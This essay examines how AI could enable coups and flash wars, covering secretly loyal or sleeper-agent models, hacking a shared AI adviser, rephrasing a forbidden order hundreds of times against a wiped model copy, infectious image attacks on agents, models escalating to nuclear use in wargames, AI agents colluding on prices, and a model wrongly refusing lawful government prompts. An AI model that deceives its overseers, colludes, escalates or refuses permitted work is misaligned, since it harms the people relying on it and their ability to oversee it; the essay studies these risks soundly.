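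*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, a level well beyond the AI that existed at the time.

The simplest way for a leader to use AI to seize power is to have AI that is openly loyal to him. A head of state is often already the formal head of the armed forces, so it seems reasonable for him to ask that military robots follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, and the robots obey some illegal orders.

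Loyal AI could also help a leader who never uses soldiers. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With enough AI auditors, a president could investigate the taxes of everyone who donated to the opposition, without needing clerks who might leak the list to a newspaper.

The head of an AI company could also order AI researchers to make its next model secretly loyal to him while it appeared to serve its customers. That model could then build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them controlled an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought says such deception is currently basic and easy to discover, and that creating it takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. It expects such deception to become easier to create and harder to discover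 as AI takes over AI research and fewer people watch how companies build their models.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the best AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive or a president could demand a version without safety limits. Someone with a far better hacking model than anyone else's might take over military robots built by others. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who might have refused to take part then see no point in refusing.

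A low capability ceiling would weaken this last route the most, because competitors would catch up. Secret loyalties would probably also become easier to find, because auditors could study the same models for years. But a low ceiling would do almost nothing to prevent open loyalty, because a government could automate a few battalions without superhuman AI. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

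Forethought thinks the danger exists whether or not developers learn to give AI the right goals. If they learn how, they can also make AI loyal to a single person. If they don't, somebody might stage a coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lose power to it.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that coups will become harder to prevent once militaries and police forces depend on AI. Today, a constitution survives partly because most people with guns won't join a coup and don't expect their colleagues to. Once armed machines replace those people, whether a coup succeeds will depend on whose orders the machines were trained to follow, and a ruler whom almost everyone opposes could stay in power.

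Shulman also thinks AI could be more transparent than people, so rival groups could each verify how a system works. Nobody can be sure before promoting a general that he wouldn't support a coup, but opposing parties might be able to inspect how the army trained its AI and check that it wouldn't help any of them seize power. They would have to do this before deployment, because a leader who already commanded the robots would have little reason to let his opponents inspect them.

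### Whether AI would refuse more reliably than people

Human soldiers and police officers are a weak enough check on murderous orders that AI could plausibly be a better one. In July 1942, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, ordered his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the town of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward, according to the historian Christopher Browning. Nobody could coerce an AI by threatening its family, and one that refused such orders even half the time would have been a far better safeguard than those policemen.

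But a plotter can rehearse with an AI in a way that he can't with people. Sounding out a general is dangerous, since the general may report the conversation. With a private copy of the army's model, the plotter could try the same order in 300 different wordings and wipe the copy's memory each time. Suppose the model refuses 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses all 300 is

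0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

He would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding a wording that worked, and he could then send it to every robot at once. Forethought similarly warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military AI to support a coup. It recommends keeping logs of how people use powerful models, including people at the top, and having AI alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. A model that reported the first of the 300 attempts would be much more like the general.

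Armies worry about the opposite, that AI will refuse orders it should obey. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice or negligence. People could die if an army's AI made a similar mistake under fire.

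Even a very accurate model would wrongly refuse many lawful orders, because illegal orders are rare. Imagine that an army gives its AI a million orders a year, ten of them illegal. If the AI catches all ten but also refuses one lawful order in a thousand, it makes about 1,000 wrong refusals and ten right ones. Officers would learn that a refusal was nearly always an error and ask for a way to override it. The safeguard would then depend on who controlled the override.

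Preventing coups by people also conflicts with preventing takeovers by AI, because a weapon that can disobey its commander for good reasons can also disobey for bad ones. The conflict is much smaller if the weapon can refuse only by stopping, since a drone that responds to a questionable order by landing can't occupy a ministry. Forethought suggests remote off-switches that don't rely on the AI's judgment. These would help against rebellious robots, but a president who controlled the switch could also turn off the robots defending parliament.

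### Who decides what is unlawful

The main proposal for building refusal into AI is to make it obey the law. In the 2025 paper *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They warned about "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users but willing to break the law for them. They thought the requirement mattered most for AI that exercises government power. Forethought recommends a similar rule, but would also forbid AI to help anyone insert secret loyalties into AI systems or get around an AI company's security, because some of these actions might be legal.

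A rule that robots must follow the law only works if someone other than the ruler can say what the law is. If the robots accept the word of the president's lawyers, the president can do what he likes. If they wait for a court, an emergency may be over before they act. If they rely on their own reading of the law, the people who trained them can strongly influence the answer. In a constitutional crisis, the court and the president may each claim that the other is breaking the law.

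Under military law, human soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders but can generally presume that other orders are lawful. AI could follow the same standard. It would probably refuse an order to arrest the supreme court. It would be much less help against a leader who persuaded the legislature to grant emergency powers, used them to postpone an election, and then told the police to clear away protesters, because by then each order might be legal. In a dictatorship, law-following AI would enforce the dictator's laws more thoroughly than people do.

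Simpler rules would leave less to interpret. For example, Forethought tentatively proposes that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human troops could deal with an uprising. It also suggests putting small groups of weapons under separate junior officers. A general who wanted to use all the weapons would have to persuade those officers, which would bring back something like the 20 commanders. Both rules keep people in jobs that AI might do faster, so an army that feared a faster rival would be reluctant to adopt these rules.

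Forethought admits that a determined leader might remove many of these safeguards. It still thinks they would prevent some coups, because many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Nobody can know in advance who will be able to stage a coup, so most powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to the rules early.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic, which develops Claude, have already fought over limits on military AI. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but by January 2026 they allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a portal through which the Pentagon planned to offer AI to more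 than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is a serious problem with limiting AI to "all lawful uses." If a law lets officials look at some record because nobody imagined they could look at everyone's, AI can greatly expand surveillance without anyone breaking the law.

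Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

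Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. One of the laws he relied on defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

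Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the commanders' objections are understandable. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor of essential AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

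The fear of sabotage had much weaker support. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that once the military has a model, the company can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The two limits existed only in the contract, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. If a general had used Claude to spy on Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only through news reports.

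The courts disagreed about what the government had done. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, saying "we are very close here".

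On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under another law. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

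On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

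The majority's reasoning could be a problem for law-following AI. To refuse to help with a coup, an AI must be able to refuse some orders that its commander calls lawful, and an army could call such an AI unreliable. The problem is smaller if the army agrees to the refusals in advance, because the majority was worried about a supplier blocking work that the military believed its contract allowed. But since January 2026, the Pentagon's policy has been to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, which leaves suppliers little room to negotiate refusals.

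The case also shows how hard it is to tell what is lawful when one has to act. One court found the government's actions illegal after six months, and four weeks later another court upheld a closely related action. An AI that received Hegseth's order on 27 February could not have looked up whether it was lawful.

### Whether several vendors restore the check

The Pentagon soon found replacements. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael estimated in September that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved from Claude to other companies' models. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake because any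 company can fall behind its competitors.

Forethought also wants armies to buy from several vendors, but for a different reason. If one company's models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, the other companies' models could still resist. This protects well against a treacherous supplier if the suppliers are really independent. If they all used one company's AI to design their robots, that company might be able to corrupt every supplier's robots. A single vendor's share of the army could also be large enough for a coup if the rest hesitated.

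Having several vendors gives much less protection against the customer. If a president can lawfully command all the robots and every vendor has trained its robots to obey him, the number of vendors makes no difference. Having several may even weaken the check that vendors place on the customer, because each becomes easier to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors to choose from. Forethought expects terms of service to be a useful safeguard partly because governments can't change them unilaterally. But the Pentagon didn't have to change Anthropic's terms, because it could buy from companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

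Vendors could act as a check on the government only if they all insisted on the same limits or a law imposed those limits on every contract. Courts and legislatures could also have their own AI, from different suppliers than the army's. Similarly, Shulman argues that people might doubt what ChatGPT told them about regulating OpenAI, but would find a conclusion harder to dismiss if an AI built by their own political side had reached it too. If a judge's AI agreed with the army's AI that an order was legal, their agreement would be some evidence that it was.

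None of these systems is close to replacing the infantry. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles unclassified paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. On the government systems, the official couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The classified work is more consequential. It includes Maven, a Palantir system that helps staff interpret intelligence and identify targets, but people still give the orders.

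AI may remove the human check on surveillance well before it removes the check on armed force. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informants for a population of some 16 million. The AI models of 2026 can already do much of the work of reading messages and files. A government that used AI for this work would need far fewer people, so there would be fewer who might object, leak information or deliberately misplace files.

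### What police AI does now

Police forces mainly use AI to find people and to process information. Face recognition is the best-measured use. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras and made 962 arrests with their help. It reported that ten of about 2,000 alerts were false, or one in 200. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, which is worrying, though ten cases are too few to say much about the size of the bias.

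Results can be much worse with other software or settings. In December 2025, the British government published tests of the program that police use to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, when the right person wasn't in the database, the program still returned a match in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent.

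The harm also depends on what officers do with a match. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least eight people after face recognition matches, without taking basic steps such as checking an alibi. The newspaper later found that police in New Orleans had secretly received live alerts from a private camera network. The software worked as the officers wanted, but they were ignoring a city ordinance that limited face recognition to specific searches.

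AI also writes police reports. Draft One, from the company Axon, drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then corrects it. In a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024, officers who used it didn't write reports any faster. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested such software, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A wrong word in an account of why an officer fired a gun is harder to catch than that, and such reports are often the main evidence of what happened. A 2025 California law requires police to disclose when AI has drafted a report and to keep the first draft.

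General chatbots have also caused errors. In late 2025, West Midlands Police in England supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans attending a football match in Birmingham. Its intelligence cited trouble at an earlier match against West Ham, but that match had never taken place. The chief constable first denied that his force had used AI, then told Parliament in January 2026 that the false information had come from Microsoft Copilot. A false report can influence a decision about thousands of people even if neither the AI nor the officers intended to produce one.

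Drones come closest to doing an officer's job. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, and many other American departments now do the same. A drone often arrives first, and its video sometimes shows that no officer needs to go. But a person typically supervises the flight and decides how to respond, and officers still make the arrests. A police chief who ordered an illegal mass arrest in 2026 would need nearly as many officers to carry it out as in 2016.

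Finding people to arrest takes far fewer officers than arresting them. In May 2025, an officer in Texas searched for a woman who had had an abortion, using a network of more than 83,000 cameras that read number plates. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety, but records that came out later described a death investigation. The news site 404 Media reported that the search included cameras in states where abortion is legal. Without the network, the officer would have had to ask police in those states for help, and some of them might have refused.

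## What happens when rival AI systems meet at machine speed

Governments and companies that can trust their own AI still have to deal with everyone else's. Two systems can cause a disaster together even if each does exactly what its owner wants and neither owner intends harm, because the systems react to each other faster than a person can step in.

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found that Amazon was listing new copies of a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, for more than $1.7 million. Two booksellers had left their prices to software. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in. Either rule makes sense by itself, but together they multiplied both prices each day by

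0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27.

Eisen watched the price climb past $23 million before one of the sellers corrected it.

The same arithmetic applies to threats or attacks. If one side answers every move with one a times as strong, and the other answers that with one b times as strong, then after n rounds a first move of size x has grown to

x × (a × b)^n.

If a × b is below 1, the exchange dies out, and faster systems end it sooner. But suppose it is 1.1, and a person needs five minutes to work out what is going on. At one round a minute, the moves are 1.6 times as strong by the time the person steps in. At one round a second, the formula makes them more than two trillion times as strong, so in practice the systems would run out of money or missiles first.

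### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied that day's trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' timeline, which they quote, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when markets were already unsettled. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

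The rule rested on the implicit assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But many of the buyers were fast trading firms that hold contracts only briefly, and they were soon selling to each other. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 percent rule, the fund had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that trading. The firms couldn't absorb the fund's contracts for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all such middlemen never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

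By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, recorded a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second. Sales of just 1,100 contracts had caused it. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When the market reopened, the price steadied and then climbed.

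The trouble had already spread to ordinary shares, where it lasted longer. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than a few minutes earlier, and shares in some large companies sold for a penny. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved during the 2010 flash crash much as they had on the three days before it. Their programs hadn't malfunctioned. The crash isn't a clear example of harmless systems causing harm when they interact, though, because a London trader named Navinder Sarao had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which made prices look likely to fall. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016, and experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

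The five-second pause was a kind of circuit breaker. Afterwards the SEC, the American markets regulator, worked with the exchanges to limit how far a single stock's price could move before trading in it paused. On 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading more than a thousand times, yet the prices of many funds still diverged from the value of the shares they held. Even an imperfect circuit breaker relies on an exchange that can stop all traders at once and cancel trades afterwards.

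### From a flash crash to a flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, has warned for years about a "flash war". He told 80,000 Hours that fighting could come to resemble stock trading, with interactions so fast that people struggle to control escalation. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of regulators' power to take a stock offline.

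Suppose two navies send armed drone boats to patrol the same strait, with orders to defend themselves and the other boats on their side. A fault makes one boat jam a rival's radar. The rival's boats treat jamming as the start of an attack and sink the boat responsible. The first side's other boats fire back, and missile batteries on shore join in because they may have only seconds before they become targets. Apart from the fault, each system has followed a reasonable rule. Both admirals learn of the battle only after it is over, and the sinkings can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades. Neither admiral could have stopped the battle alone, because one who paused only his own boats would have lost them.

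No flash war has happened, and there are good reasons to doubt that one would escalate far. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and none has started a war. Armies take days or weeks to move, so a battle lasting a few seconds would leave most of both sides' forces where they were. Governments can also choose to treat a clash as an accident. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane and the Chinese pilot died, but the two governments settled the matter within two weeks.

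The argument is stronger when an attack could, within minutes, do damage that no government could ignore, such as an attack on a power grid or on missiles that a country must fire or lose. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, notes that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from these decisions, but may do so because an enemy has, even if the enemy's machines make worse decisions. Capping AI capabilities at a low level wouldn't help much, since computers already react far faster than people.

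### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Scharre opens his book *Army of None* with a night when a person had time to think. Earlier, on 1 September 1983, Soviet forces had shot down an airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. The Soviet Union feared retaliation and was on high alert (AI and Faith's review of the book, also titled *Army of None*).

On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that received warnings from the new Oko satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

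The minutes that Petrov and his superiors spent assessing the warning were a safeguard against escalation, though it is an exaggeration to say that he saved the world by himself. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

An AI might have reached the same conclusion if its designers had given it sensible numbers. Say the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites gave a false alarm one night in a thousand. Even if they never missed an attack, the chance that an alarm was real would be

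0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. If the designers had shared their leaders' fears and put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would have had about a 50 percent chance of being real. Nobody knows the right number, because there has never been a nuclear attack of this kind to learn from. And if the other side's AI responded to signs of Soviet alarm by preparing its own missiles, the next warning would look more believable than the first.

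### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such crises. The best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, had five models run countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design, in which eight AI-run nations dealt with each other for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, which teaches a model to prefer answers that people rate highly.

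When the 2025 study added two simple, non-technical changes to the same game, escalation fell substantially. This suggests that some of the aggression came from how the researchers had set up the models. An army could fix that problem, but only if it knew the problem existed.

Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shift when details of the scenario change.

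*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed nuclear wargame experiment so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it would do. It then privately chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

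In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model used them or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

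Gemini chose all-out war once. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents. In one, it had ordered a nuclear campaign that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned this into all-out war.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models mostly played as if a × b in the formula above were greater than 1.

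GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost to the other models every time. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, but someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would still have thought it almost too peaceful.

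The opponent also mattered. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Testing each country's model separately can't show what will happen when the models meet, and an army can't easily test its model against an enemy's secret one.

### What a simulated crisis can show

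A single counterexample in these games can disprove that a model is always cautious. The games can also reveal unexpected influences on a model's decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision after nine fixed rounds of rising tension, and changed only the language of the question. Asking in Japanese could keep a model from recommending a launch. A ministry that tested an AI adviser in English and then used it in another language might therefore get different advice in the same crisis.

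The games are much weaker evidence of how often AI would start a nuclear war. Payne's models had to win or lose, and in some scenarios he told them that their opportunity might never come again. No humans played the same game, so his results can't show that people would have been more restrained under those rules. He also says the human taboo on using nuclear weapons may have survived since 1945 partly because nobody has faced enough pressure to break it.

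Models may also treat a simulation as only a game. The Japanese-language study presented the launch decision as a move in an academic exercise because this got all nine models to take part. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that more abstract wargames may involve less moral judgment, so it used more realistic targeting decisions. Its three models still chose some civilian targets over 90 simulations, though Gemini 2.5 did so much less often than LLaMA 3.1. Added realism therefore didn't eliminate the problem, although even these simulations had no real victims.

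Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to advise a president, who can ignore the advice. That advice would be harder to ignore if the president had four minutes to decide, the model had drawn on far more information than a person could read, and the generals' own AI advisers agreed with it.

### AI agents in markets

Experiments with AI agents in markets have found problems at much lower stakes. Economists led by Sara Fish reported in 2024 that GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms soon charged more than they would have under normal competition. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' reactions to one another settled down instead of spiralling, and the firms profited at their customers' expense.

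Other agents have colluded openly. The company Andon Labs tests models by having them run competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to make as much money as they can. In a test published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices, including $3 for a bottle of water. This is some evidence that AI systems working for different owners can coordinate when they benefit from it, which Karnofsky's argument assumes. But these systems were coordinating to serve their owners, which is far from joining a revolt.

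Markets run by AI may also reward speed over quality. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace where AI shoppers dealt with AI sellers, and found that the shoppers strongly preferred the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. A seller in such a market would have good reason to stop checking its agent's offers before they went out.

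Errors can spread between agents too. The 2024 paper *Agent Smith* simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and exchanged images. One agent started with a doctored image that made it misbehave and pass the image on. The number of affected agents grew exponentially. If it doubled every round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds. This attack requires someone to make the image maliciously, but an honest mistake could spread the same way if agents repeat it to one another.

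### Targeting and drones in recent wars

Armies already use AI to choose targets faster than people could. The Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers and reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers said an internal check had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

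At 20 seconds each, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be listed by mistake. A person would technically have approved every strike, but 20 seconds isn't long enough to discover that the database has confused two cousins.

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason for autonomy. Small attack drones often lose their radio link in the last few hundred metres, so developers have added software that keeps steering towards a target after the pilot has selected it. A 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The pilot still picks the target, but if civilians walk into view after the link fails, nobody can call off the attack.

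Drones that choose their own targets are rarer. Activists say armed forces have used them in a few places but not yet widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Deen, in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), describes autonomous weapons, mainly drones, as a growing part of the wars in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran, and of civil wars in Africa. Both accounts are uncertain because outsiders can seldom tell from wreckage or a video whether a person or a program chose the target.

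None of these systems has yet produced anything like a flash war. They mostly attack people, vehicles and buildings, which don't respond in milliseconds. That could change as both sides in a war send out large numbers of drones to hunt each other's drones.

### Whether AI makes force more careful

People also make mistakes under pressure, and AI could prevent some of them. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. They fired partly because crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them, when the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. An AI system that acted on the recorded data would not have made that error, though it might still have fired because of other evidence.

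The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because he doesn't want to die, while a robot can wait until someone in the car opens fire. A robot also has no urge to avenge a dead friend, and it can record everything it does.

But automation has also caused deaths. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had very little time, relied on the system's identification and fired, killing both airmen. The *Vincennes* crew might have saved 290 lives by trusting their computers more, but the Patriot crew should have trusted theirs less, and neither could easily have known which situation they were in.

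Greater accuracy can also lead to more deaths if it makes strikes easier. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had found 100 in a single day. Suppose people wrongly chose 20 percent of their 50 targets, and the AI wrongly chose 10 percent of its 100. The AI would have half the error rate, but it would choose 10 wrong targets in a day, as many as people had chosen in a year. Civilians' safety therefore depends on how many strikes an army decides to carry out, as well as how often they go wrong.

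### The rules on human control

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and ThePrint reports that binding international standards for them are almost nonexistent. The ordinary laws of war still apply, so an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Russia and the United States say these laws are enough. Other countries want new rules because the existing ones place duties on people and states, which may leave nobody responsible when a machine picks the wrong target.

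Some governments have their own rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was a political statement and included no inspections.

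Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade working on a wider agreement. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report with elements of a possible agreement, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft they had been discussing called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The Red Cross praised the draft's definition of autonomous weapons and urged countries not to weaken it (ICRC, 2026).

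Countries reached the agreement partly because they could read its text differently. Turkey declared that the references to human control create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, an officer could turn on a drone and let it choose its own targets for an hour, as long as he used good judgment when he turned it on.

In November, countries met in Geneva to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. ABC News reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a convention ratified by 128 countries,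 any of which can block a decision.

A strong treaty would still leave much of the flash-war problem unsolved, because it would govern only how each country controls its own weapons. In the example of the two navies, both admirals could have exercised careful judgment when they launched their boats. Rivals would also need rules for what happens when their machines meet. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies is a precedent. It required ships to keep their distance and banned simulated attacks on each other. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Two countries could sign one without waiting for the other 126, but they would have to agree on which signals mean "stop" and program their weapons to obey them even when an enemy sends them.

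## Whether competition spreads AI faster than safety allows

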